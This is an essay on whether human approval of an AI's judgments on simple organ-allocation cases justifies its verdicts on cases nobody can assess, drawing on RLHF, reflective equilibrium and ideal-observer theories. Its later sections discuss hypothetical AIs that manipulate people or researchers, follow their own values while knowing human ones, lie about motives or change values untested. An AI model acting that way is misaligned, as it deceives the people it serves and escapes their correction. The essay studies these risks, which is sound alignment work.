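# Can human approval justify an AI's judgments on cases no person can assess?

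## The question and the argument to be tested

Developers train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human judgments about what is right, fair or helpful, and people check these systems by approving or correcting their outputs. This check works best where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The systems can also judge matters too complex for anyone to assess, and it is much less clear how much the earlier approval supports those judgments. The problem belongs partly to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and partly to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with when beliefs are justified.

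In an invented example, a country has too few donor organs, and a panel of doctors, patients and members of the public advises on who should get them. The panel can judge a choice between two patients. If they are alike except that one would gain twenty years of life from the only available kidney and the other five, the panel picks the first and can explain why. Engineers train an AI on thousands of such choices until its answers match the panel's. The health ministry then asks the AI for a ten-year national schedule for 10,000 patients, setting out who should be offered which organ as organs arrive and as patients get sicker, recover or die. Nobody on the panel can tell whether the schedule it produces is any good. Does the panel's approval of the AI's choices between two patients give anyone a reason to accept the schedule?

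The choice between two patients is a simple case, one that people can assess well enough to tell whether an answer is right. The schedule is a hard case, one that no person can assess directly. A verdict is the AI's judgment on a particular case. Endorsement is human approval of a verdict, a method, a whole system or a general principle.

The example is close to existing practice. According to *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021), about 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and working out the best way to distribute the supply is already "too complex for any human being". Transplant centres therefore use algorithms.

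### How a case can be beyond people

Some ethical cases are simple, but a short description doesn't make a case simple. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked volunteers the same questions about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants and gave five facts about each patient. When one patient plainly had the stronger claim, more than 99% of answers agreed, and individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. Other pairs, described by the same five facts, split the participants as evenly as 53 to 47, and individuals departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time.

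Size is the most obvious reason a case can be hard. Ten thousand patients make nearly 50 million pairs. If the panel spent a minute on each pair and worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, it would need more than 400 years to compare them all. But 420 panels could do it in one year, so size alone is more likely to put a case beyond one person than beyond a whole country.

A deeper difficulty is that considerations interact. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that many people see having five or ten children as a reason to give a patient the kidney, but that it may count for nothing if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A short time on the waiting list may count less against a patient whose rivals were diagnosed earlier because they had better doctors. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds of patient. Three features give eight kinds of patient and 28 possible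 pairs, and 289 people in one experiment compared all 28. Twenty features give about a million kinds of patient and some 550 billion pairs.

The decisions in a schedule also affect one another, since an organ that goes to one patient can't go to another. Hospitals also adapt to the rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) presents data showing that misaligned incentives in US heart allocation already do harm. Even 50 million correct answers about pairs would therefore not be enough to produce a correct schedule.

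Sometimes people can't assess a case because they lack a concept it requires. A surgeon in 1850, half a century before the discovery of blood groups, could have read every line of a modern allocation table without being able to judge the column for blood type. More time or more surgeons would not have helped. An AI might likewise sort patients by a quantity people have no concept of. Whether ethics contains anything of this kind is conjecture.

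In the last kind of case, people can give an answer, but it depends on how the question is put. Suppose the panel approves the schedule when it hears how many patients will live and rejects it when it hears how many will die waiting. Whoever words the question can then decide whether the panel endorses the schedule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such effects of order and wording as errors to correct for, and suggest predicting what people would say after seeing both versions. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them each time they repeated a pair, and across their two studies answers to the controversial pairs changed 10 to 18% of the time. Days also passed between sessions, so moods and second thoughts may account for some of those changes.

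### What a group with time and tools can assess

Institutions can assess many cases that one unaided person cannot. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs organ allocation in the United States, asked people to compare pairs of patient profiles, such as a child and an adult who can no longer have dialysis. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part, about two thirds of them professionals at transplant hospitals, and that the exercise produced a weight for each consideration, for a committee to use in designing a national policy. A faster simulator later cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* presents results from 50,000 simulated policies, none of which a committee member could have worked through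 by hand.

Researchers can test such tools against the past. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* covers 2006 to 2017, and its simulated waiting lists, transplant numbers and age distributions closely matched the historical ones. Tools can also mislead everyone who relies on them. The US network introduced a new scoring system for lungs in March 2023, after simulations had suggested that it would bring more transplants to patients with blood type O. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that their transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants rose for every other blood type. The simulation had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, which doesn't happen in practice. The network changed the score on September 27, 2023, according to *Early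 Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification* (2025) estimates that type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants without the delay.

The network found this mistake within months because anyone can count transplants and everyone agreed that the number for type O should not have fallen. Counting cannot show whether a policy gives a child the right priority over an adult who has waited twelve years. No single person can assess the ten-year schedule. A group with unlimited time and tools might be able to, depending on how far people can check the schedule indirectly, for instance piece by piece.

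### Training on human feedback

In training on human feedback, human raters look at a model's outputs, often two at a time, and mark the better one. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to make outputs of the approved kind more likely. In a common version, a second model first learns to predict the raters' marks, and the main model trains on those predictions because people could never read enough outputs themselves. Much of the approval used in this version is therefore a prediction of what raters would approve.

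For organ allocation, researchers have mostly used a simpler relative of this method, training models directly on people's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used decisions from 132 people, who each chose between patients in 40 pairs. They trained four small language models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy on the test decisions from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did just as well, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from disagreement among the people. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the trained models learned to choose that option too, but mostly on pairs where the person had not hesitated.

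The invented AI has learned better than these, since it matches the panel on simple cases. All the test pairs in the experiment were of the same kind as the training pairs. A good score on them is therefore evidence about further pairs of that kind, but not about the schedule, which isn't a pair.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers explain how judgments about cases can support general conclusions through reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted those judgments and their general principles to fit each other. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for logic in 1955. On Goodman's view, a rule of inference is justified if it fits the particular inferences people accept, and people should give up a particular inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. For example, a gambler who feels that red is "due" after a run of black should dismiss that feeling,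 because it conflicts with rules about chance that explain many other sound inferences.

John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out the usual procedure. It begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for principles that would account for those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, they may revise either one. An earlier version of the entry gives a medical example. Many people first believe that rationing treatment by age is as wrong as rationing it by race. They may then notice that everyone ages but no one changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lives, need not leave one person worse off than another.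 Some are surprised to find that they come to accept age limits under certain conditions.

The method has a narrow form and a wide one. If the organ panel wrote down rules that matched its choices and resolved a few inconsistencies, it would reach a narrow equilibrium. A second panel with different starting views could do the same and end up with different rules, and the narrow method would give no way to choose between them. To reach a wide equilibrium, the panel would also have to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and be ready to give up some of its first judgments. Most moral philosophers who defend the method defend the wide form. They present it as an account of when a belief is justified, which leaves open whether the belief is true. Critics reply that making prejudices consistent does not justify them.

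Reflective equilibrium and training are superficially similar, since both move back and forth between cases and something more general. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) treats reflective equilibrium as compatible with the repeated cycles in which developers adjust language models. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts the analogy but points out that optimization looks for the best solution to an objective fixed in advance, whereas people seeking reflective equilibrium revise the principles and judgments themselves. In ordinary training on human feedback, the raters' ratings are the objective, and the procedure has no step at which a good argument from the model could show that a rating was wrong. An AI that matches the raters perfectly therefore also reproduces any judgments they would have withdrawn on reflection.

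### The AI's justification and people's reliance on it

The AI's verdict and people's reliance on it might each need justifying. The verdict is justified if the schedule rests on good reasons, properly weighed, and the reliance is justified if the minister and the patients have good grounds for acting on the schedule. Either can be justified without the other. A stranger may know the safe path across a marsh while a traveller who has just met the stranger has no reason to follow. A thermometer has no reasons for its readings, but people are justified in relying on it because they have tested it.

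Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a modest kind of reliance on AI. A surgeon, woken at three in the morning, picks a patient for a kidney and then consults an AI trained on the surgeon's own past choices. If the AI agrees, the surgeon may be more confident. If it disagrees, the surgeon has reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague. This works because the surgeon already has a view of the case to compare with the AI's. Nobody has such a view of the ten-year schedule, so people who rely on the AI there need another justification. The obvious candidate is that they endorsed its simple verdicts in the past.

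### The argument in four steps

The case for relying on that endorsement runs as follows.

1. People rightly endorse the AI's verdicts on simple cases.
2. The AI's verdicts on hard cases come from the same way of judging.
3. So the justification for the simple verdicts carries over to the hard ones.
4. So general principles that fit both sets of verdicts are justified.

In the example, the panel rightly approves the AI's choices between two patients, and the AI judges in the same way when it draws up the schedule, so the schedule is justified. Officials then notice that the schedule and the pairwise choices both fit a rule, for example that no length of waiting outweighs ten years of expected life, and write that rule into law.

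Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) make the most similar published argument in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*. They suggest training an AI on very large samples of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases, then giving it the long, complex dilemmas that hospital ethics committees face. They have a good reason for this, which is that people respond well to simple cases but have too little attention and working memory to consider all of a complex case at once, so their intuitions change with the part they are focusing on. If that is the only problem, people already have the right way of judging and lack only the capacity to apply it to complex cases, which a machine could supply.

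Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also explain why this may not be the only problem. Signs of lung cancer in one set of patients are likely to look much the same in the next. It is less clear that the trade-offs people accept in easy ethical cases still hold in difficult ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They conclude that such an AI could usefully inform a committee's decisions but should not replace them, which is a much weaker claim than step 3.

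Step 3 also means different things depending on whether it is about the AI's justification or people's. The first requires the shared way of judging to be good for schedules as well as for pairs. The second requires people to have evidence that it is, which they cannot get in the usual way, by looking at the schedule and seeing that it is right.

We can't test any of the steps until we settle what "right" means for a case like the schedule, which is the subject of the next section, "What would make a verdict on a hard case correct". "Choosing the human judgments to build on" covers step 1. "Why agreement on simple cases does not settle the hard ones" and "Testing the extension where answers are known" cover step 2, the first by argument and the second by experiment. Three sections then cover what could support step 3 if agreement on simple cases is not enough: "Checking a verdict in parts",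 "Passing approval up a chain of AIs" and "Support that does not depend on people judging the case". "Deriving principles from verdicts people cannot check" covers step 4.

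## What would make a verdict on a hard case correct

The organ panel's approval could be evidence that the AI chose correctly between two patients, or it could be what makes the choice correct. If it is evidence, the panel can be mistaken, as a jury is when it convicts an innocent person. If it makes the choice correct, the panel is more like a group of friends voting on where to eat, who may be unable to choose wrongly because the right restaurant is the one most of them want.

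The difference matters most for the schedule. If approval is evidence of correctness, the AI's record on pairs of patients may be some evidence that its schedule is correct, much as a doctor's record with common illnesses is some evidence that they can treat a rare one. If approval is what makes a verdict correct, the AI was right about the pairs, but there may be no correct schedule, because nobody can approve or reject one with understanding. Anyone who still calls a schedule correct must then appeal to the approval people would give if they could understand it.

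Developers seldom state which view they take. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's outputs. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. Raters may provide evidence about a fact or about what their community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public might, in which case their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if the designers think it is mistaken.

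The organ panel plausibly gives evidence on some questions and exercises authority on others. Its doctors give evidence when they estimate how long a kidney will last. The members may be exercising authority when they decide how much a child's youth should count against an adult's twelve years of waiting. Coyne recommends that developers separate such questions, partly because disagreement among people reporting a fact suggests that someone has made an error, while disagreement among people representing a divided public is to be expected.

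### Three standards

A correct verdict might be one that matches a truth independent of people, one that people endorse now, or one that they would endorse after ideal reflection.

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the schedule could be wrong even if every person alive approved of it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that disagreement between humans and an AI with its own ethical views would not count against universal moral truths, since either side could be badly mistaken. For a realist, the panel's approval is only as reliable as its members' moral judgment. If people judge simple cases reliably, an AI that matches them is reliable on those cases too, which gives some reason to hope that its method works more widely. But if most people undervalue the lives of disabled patients, the AI's agreement with them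 shows only that it has learned the same mistake. Someone who doubts a sum can check it by counting objects, but nobody has found a comparable check on moral judgments that doesn't rely on other moral judgments.

Present endorsement is much easier to measure, because surveys and votes can record it and nobody has to imagine an improved version of anyone. If it is the standard, the panel's approval proves the simple verdicts right, but not the schedule, which the panel hasn't approved. The panel could vote to let the AI draw up the schedule. Coyne notes that governments delegate authority this way when they create independent agencies. The schedule would then be legitimate because of that vote, and the AI's record on pairs would matter only as a reason to hold the vote.

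Present endorsement also gives poor results when people are misinformed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe a person who wants to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. It seems wrong to call the drink good for that person. The natural correction is to ask what the person would want if they knew what was in the glass, which leads to the standard of ideal reflection.

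### Improving the judge

Philosophers have applied this correction both to morality and to what is good for an individual. For morality, Roderick Firth proposed an "ideal observer" in 1952, who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience involved, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. On his theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Firth's theory belongs to a family of theories that define morality through the reactions of certain kinds of individuals, including some in which the individual is God (*Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, 2004).

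The best-known formula for an individual's good is Peter Railton's, from 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces the steps that lead to it.

1. Something is good for a person if the person wants it. This fails when someone wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.
2. Something is good for a person if they would want it knowing all about it. But they may also need to know the alternatives, to understand what they are told, and to have experienced what each option is like.
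3. Something is good for a person if they would want it with all that knowledge, understanding and experience, and with no errors in working out how to get what they want. But someone so improved may want things that are no use to the real person. The improved version of a labourer with little schooling might love proving theorems, which doesn't make a hard theorem good for the labourer.
4. Something is good for a person if their improved self, thinking about the real person's situation, would want the real person to want it. This is Railton's formula.

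David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) gives a more general version, in which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists questions that this definition leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Both matter for the schedule. The organ panel, the country's patients and humanity as a whole might endorse different schedules, even after reflecting under the same conditions.

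In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for machines, called coherent extrapolated volition. This is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, so far as people's wishes would then converge. A comment under crazy88's post describes how it might work. An AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions and separates the person's basic values from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person with the bleach would ask for water. crazy88 and the co-author present the method as a way for an AI to find out what is good for someone, not as a definition of it, so it could be useful even if it sometimes gave a wrong answer. A single clear wrong answer would count against a definition.

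It isn't obvious why an improved person's opinion should count for more than an actual person's. If there is an independent truth, better-informed people are more likely to find it. But according to a passage by the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, most defenders of these theories believe that ideal responses make the verdict true, rather than track an independent truth. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch challenges them to explain why some human responses deserve this role and others don't. The bleach example suggests part of an answer. The person wanted water, so correcting the mistake about the glass respects what they wanted. This is a good reason for giving people more facts, but a weaker reason for making them more patient or more impartial, unless they already want to be.

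If ideal reflection is the standard, the panel's approval of simple verdicts is evidence of what its members would think after reflecting. That evidence is good where reflection would change little, as in the choice between a patient who would gain twenty years of life and one who would gain five, but worse where the members have never heard the best arguments against their view. The schedule is correct if the panel would endorse it after ideal reflection, and the AI has to work that out from what the members said about pairs before reflecting that way.

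### Whether the improved judge still speaks for the person

crazy88 and the co-author summarize four objections that David Sobel raised to theories of this kind in 1994. The first is that people's outlooks change over time, so each person has many ideal selves, one for each moment of life, and these may disagree. The second is that people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can bias them about another. An ideal self might avoid this by living each life in turn, forgetting it, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel's third objection is that he doubts anyone who suddenly remembered so many lives could judge them fairly, or would even stay sane. The fourth is that an ideal self, used to a far better existence, might decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead.

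Connie Rosati's 1995 objections bear more directly on an AI that speaks for people. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, someone who freely points out friends' faults may lack empathy. That person's ideal self needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and may then wish the real person were kinder, but the real person may not care what the ideal self wishes. Rosati also doubts that one judge could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. Such a judge would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

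The same could happen to the panel. Suppose its improved members have imagined the life of every patient in the country and no longer feel that the parent of a small child has any special claim. The real members could reasonably object that these values are not their own.

To deal with Sobel's objections, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament. An AI would simulate several versions of a person, starting from different times of life and developing along different paths, and the versions would vote and trade. Voting combines the many voices, and no version has to live every life and forget it. They concede that the parliament might still find ordinary life worthless. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, picking members at random could also produce "a vote by the mad".

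Other replies keep the improved judge closer to the real person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. A tactless person who would like to be kinder therefore already has a reason to listen to the improved judge. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends merely informed preferences, as distinct from ideal ones. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory.

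These replies work less well for hard cases. People may be unable to assess a hard case even when they know everything they can know. An improved judge may therefore need abilities beyond those of any real person to assess the schedule, and the further beyond they are, the stronger Rosati's objection becomes.

Shemmer would limit this problem by letting the ideal self give only advice that it could justify to the real person, or to someone the real person has good reason to trust. Suppose an ideal self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. It may want the real person to convert too, but it can't justify that advice, so its wish doesn't count. But Shemmer also describes a person who has only ever tasted chocolate ice cream, and whose ideal self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Unless vanilla serves some goal the person already has, the ideal self can't justify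 recommending it, so the theory can't count vanilla as good for the person, although most people would. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either our intuitions or the theory that bases a person's good on desires.

For the schedule, Shemmer's restriction is hard to meet but perhaps not impossible. No member of the panel could follow the whole justification, but specialists whom the panel trusts might each follow a part. If only another AI could follow the justification, the panel would first need good reason to trust that AI.

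### Extending concepts as people would

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, starts from how people apply their concepts rather than from an improved person. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he says that much of philosophy is working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then consider someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. That person's belief is true and seems justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge, so the philosopher revises the definition, as people do when seeking reflective equilibrium.

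An AI faces the same task whenever it meets cases unlike those in its training. For example, it may have learned what "fair" means from choices between two patients and then have to apply the word to a schedule for 10,000. Carlsmith doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to do this. People who agree that cruelty is wrong may disagree about medical experiments on pigs, and there may be no single right answer. They may still care a great deal that an AI extends the concept their way, even if they can't describe that way and it depends on accidents of human psychology. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy, and compares teaching it to raising someone in a culture rather than teaching them mathematics. Different people may also reflect in different ways, which leaves open whose way an AI should follow.

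If Carlsmith is right, a verdict on a hard case is correct if people's own way of extending their concepts would lead to it. This is a form of ideal reflection, but the judge doesn't have to live every possible life. It does have to reason as people would want it to, so an AI judge needs the capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and to do it well, and the disposition to actually do it. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, since a system better than people at everything would also be better at this. He regards the disposition as the main difficulty, because an AI could know exactly how people would extend the idea of fairness and still follow a different idea of its own. Training the disposition is hard partly because ethics provides no empirical feedback. A forecaster finds out whether a prediction came true, but a philosopher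 sees at most that opinions have changed or converged, which doesn't show that the new opinion is right.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People care about not being manipulated, but have only a rough idea of what counts. Brainwashing clearly does, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person would react to anything it said, far better than a parent can with a child, and would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people were acceptable. It couldn't always ask, because there might be no time or the situation might be too complicated to explain, for instance if the AI were dealing with someone through a million bots. And if the AI can predict which wording will get a yes and which a no, then choosing the wording is itself a way of influencing the person, so the AI would have to decide whether that influence was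 acceptable before it could ask.

Carlsmith also thinks people can take this worry too far. Killing everyone or lying about one's motives is wrong on any reasonable extension of human values, so an AI can avoid the worst behaviour without subtle philosophy. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need the perfect values that a ruler of the universe would need, and its concept of honesty only has to match the human one in the cases that matter. An AI that simply avoids lying is also less likely to run into strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Some borderline cases matter less because they are borderline, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. People already get many philosophical questions wrong and carry on, and a mistake is catastrophic only if it sends them permanently down the wrong path.

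Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers first build AIs that don't go rogue, meaning that they don't do obviously dangerous things nobody intended, and then use them to help with the subtler questions. Manipulation is an exception, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. The organ schedule is mostly on the less alarming side. A wrong trade-off in it could cause deaths, but a later government could change it if someone noticed the mistake.

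### When people lack the concepts

Carlsmith's proposal assumes that human ways of reflecting lead to an answer even in cases people can't understand. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tests a similar assumption by putting humans in the AI's position. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he uses a series of imagined memoirs about humans serving ants to ask whether humans could do what the ants want, as the ants themselves conceive of it.

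In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and colonies collapse when it strikes. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them there. In the third, humans study freely and identify a deadly fungus, but still act only as before. In the fourth, they may only inform the ants, who can't understand infection. In the fifth, they may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a fungicide, and many colonies die. In the sixth, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the anthill. The ants don't know what a planet is, but the humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect this one species.

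The last memoir comes closest to ideal reflection. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaning, since ants that could understand it would no longer be ants as we know them. The Council might settle on maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect its own view of what is good for ants more than what the ants want.

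An ant could understand neither the fungicide nor the spaceship, but the two cases differ. So far as ants want anything, they want their colonies to survive, and the fungicide helps with that. None of their existing aims settles whether watching distant colonies at high speed is worthwhile. Shemmer makes a similar point that the ideal self could recommend vanilla ice cream only if it served a goal the person already had. The question of what we would endorse is therefore most likely to have an answer when the missing concept helps people get something they already want. The surgeon of 1850 had no concept of blood groups but wanted patients to survive, so we can say with confidence that the surgeon would have endorsed matching blood types. When the new concept would change what people want, the answer may depend on how they come to learn it, and there may be several answers or none.

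Most of the ten-year schedule depends on things the panel already cares about, such as years of life, waiting time and childhood. An improved panel with far more time and memory could probably rule out many schedules as clearly bad. Its members might still disagree about the rest, as real participants did about some pairs of kidney patients, and then several schedules may be equally acceptable. If the AI relied on a value that no human has conceived of, the panel would be unable to assess it, like the ants with the spaceship.

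Conitzer sees reasons to resist the analogy. People have language and culture, and with enough help they might come to understand anything that matters. Conitzer is not confident of this, and notes that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. Much may also depend on whether moral realism is true. If it is, a superintelligent AI could perhaps discover what is right without first working out what people would want, but people would have to accept the answer on the AI's authority, and they might not like it. Conitzer imagines, for example, that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

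### Judgments that evolution shaped

People's judgments about simple cases may also have an origin that gives reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection gave people many of their values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, not because they were true. They compare this to someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they were given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Members of the organ panel might similarly favour patients from their own region because loyalty to a small group once helped people survive.

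These arguments are most damaging if what makes a verdict correct is independent of people, because approval is then evidence of correctness only if people's judgments respond to the truth. In the most sweeping version, evolution undermines every moral judgment. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because deciding to do so is itself a moral judgment. Dale and Saad consider sweeping arguments the least plausible, partly because people may reasonably reject an argument that would overturn so many of their beliefs. Narrower arguments target particular attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species, so people can still use their other attitudes to correct them.

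Dale and Saad show that evolutionary explanations can discredit some values even if correct values are the ones people would endorse on ideal reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief on learning how evolution produced it. A fully informed version of that person would have learned this, so the belief is mistaken by the person's own standard. Its origin alone doesn't make it mistaken, just as the rules of etiquette aren't mistaken because they have a history. Values are better protected if their correctness depends on what people endorse now, though people may want an AI to take evidence about how values evolved into account, and then it should.

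Ordinary human feedback is unlikely to teach an AI how to do this. Dale and Saad point out that experts disagree about these arguments, so there is no agreed set of good responses to train on. An AI that first encountered such an argument after its release might change its values in ways nobody had tested. For example, one that had learned to distrust tribal loyalties might also discard the special concern people have for friends and family. Since a wrong change of values could make a safe AI dangerous, they would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, so long as people could correct it later. They suggest, among other things, training it to ask a human before any high-stakes action. In the schedule case, asking would return the decision to people who can't assess it.

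Dale and Saad prefer a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that could act only when most or all members agreed. One member might judge acts by their consequences, another by duties and a third by common sense, in the hope that no single argument would mislead them all. The proposal is untested, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it suits only situations where waiting is safe. A donated kidney is usable for only a day or two. If the parliament couldn't agree in time, people would have to choose a rule for the hospital to decide who gets the kidney.

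## Choosing the human judgments to build on

Step 1 of the argument is that people rightly endorse the AI's verdicts on simple cases. Whether their endorsement is right depends on who they are, the conditions they judge under, and what they see before they answer. A member of the organ panel might be tired, have a cousin on the waiting list, or have glanced at the AI's choice and agreed with it.

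### Rawls's filter

John Rawls (1951) worked out a way of selecting judgments in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*. He compares ethics to the study of evidence, in which philosophers of science look at how careful people weigh evidence and try to state the rules they follow. Rawls wanted to do the same for judgments about conflicting interests, so he had to say which people and which judgments to study.

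In Rawls's account, a competent moral judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and knowledge of the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and knowing their own biases. They must understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagining them, and give each the care they would give their own. Rawls deliberately leaves the judge's conclusions out of these requirements, because if competent judges were by definition people who accept certain principles, their agreement could not support those principles.

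Competent people sometimes judge badly, so Rawls adds conditions for the judgments themselves:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and "not especially difficult".
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
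5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judge does not decide by consciously applying ethical principles, since a principle gets no honest support from judgments that people made by applying it.

This filter would remove most of the judgments that researchers have collected about kidneys. The volunteers chose between patients with no actual organ at stake, so their judgments fail the third condition. Even without that condition, the pairs that split volunteers almost evenly would fail the sixth. The remaining choices are those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as twenty years of life against five. Step 1 looks safe for these choices, but they are also the least informative. An AI can learn from them that more years are better than fewer, but not how many extra years should outweigh twelve years of waiting, a question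 that must be settled repeatedly in a schedule for 10,000 patients.

Rawls leaves difficult cases out of the starting set but uses them later to test principles. A principle does well if it resolves a troublesome question, such as how to justify punishment, in a way that nearly all competent judges accept after discussion. That test works for cases that people find difficult but can still assess, so nobody could apply it to the schedule.

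Rawls later relaxed the filter. As Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, the version in *A Theory of Justice* requires little more than that the person judging be calm, confident and without a stake in the answer.

### Whether judgments need credibility of their own

Removing obvious sources of error doesn't show that the remaining judgments are right. Neither does making them consistent with one another, since the details of an invented story can be consistent too. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making judgments fit together can justify them only if some of them were credible to begin with.

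Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed this objection in 2010 with an example that Rechnitzer and Schmidt discuss. In the example, someone believes, calmly and confidently, that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. The belief passes Rawls's filter, and the person could make their other beliefs consistent with it by giving up any that conflict. Someone who starts with baseless beliefs about fruit flies and then applies good scientific methods will lose those beliefs, but Kelly and McGrath see no such guarantee in ethics. They conclude that people should start only from judgments they have some positive reason to trust. The important question is then what makes a judgment trustworthy, and reflective equilibrium doesn't answer it.

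In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy lists R. M. Hare and Peter Singer among others who have made similar objections. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls against Hare and Singer, arguing that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. Consensus removes individual quirks but not prejudices that almost everyone shares, and undervaluing the lives of disabled patients might be one of these.

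Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that critics underestimate the process of adjustment. People who seek a wide equilibrium have to answer rival views, so they can't just keep a favourite judgment and discard whatever conflicts with it. Many well-supported beliefs count against killing at random, and it is hard to think of one credible argument for it. If a belief in favour of it somehow survived, people would by then be able to explain why it had only seemed absurd. Rechnitzer and Schmidt concede that they can't prove such a belief would never survive, and that the method doesn't guarantee truth.

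Rechnitzer and Schmidt would also abolish the filter. Suppose a panel member on dialysis says angrily that the rules always pass over people like them. A strict reading of Rawls excludes the remark because the member has a stake in the matter and isn't calm, even though the remark may be the only sign of a real injustice. Filtering for confidence can mislead too. When most people thought homosexuality was a sin, those who disagreed may well have been hesitant. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would admit any judgment that somebody holds at least tentatively, and treat anger, self-interest or doubt as possible reasons to give it less weight later. They leave open whether a filter might help people who are short of time.

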